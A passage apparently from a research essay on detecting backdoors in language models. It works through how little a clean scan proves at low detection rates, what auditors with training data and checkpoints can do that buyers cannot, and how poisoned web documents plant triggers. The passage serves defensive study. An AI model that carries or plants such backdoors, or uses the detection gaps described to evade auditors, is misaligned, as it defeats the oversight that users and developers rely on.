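Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor and the scanner never raises a false alarm. At Bullwinkel and colleagues' detection rate of 88%, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 10% to 1.3%. If the scanner catches only 20% of the backdoors that real attackers plant, a clean scan lowers the chance only to 8.2%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for real attacks, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

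### What auditors have that buyers lack

The buyer of a malware classifier often has only a finished model from a supplier who may be dishonest. An auditor who works with a language model's developer may also have the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The developer may be the victim, as in the scenario that Souly and colleagues study, where an outsider places poisoned documents on the public web. Such an attacker has far less control over the model's explanations than a dishonest supplier does. If the unwanted behavior is an accident of training, there may be no attacker.

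Some evidence suggests that this extra access helps. The two competition entries that found every secret trigger both had a clean network for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study of language models by Minder and colleagues, in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

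Checkpoints are less useful if the poison was in the data from the start. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents throughout training, so a checkpoint from before the backdoor formed would also lack much of the final model's ability. Even with access to the training data, 250 unknown poisoned documents are not easy to find. But once a scanner or live monitor flags a candidate trigger, anyone with the data can search for the documents that contain that exact string.
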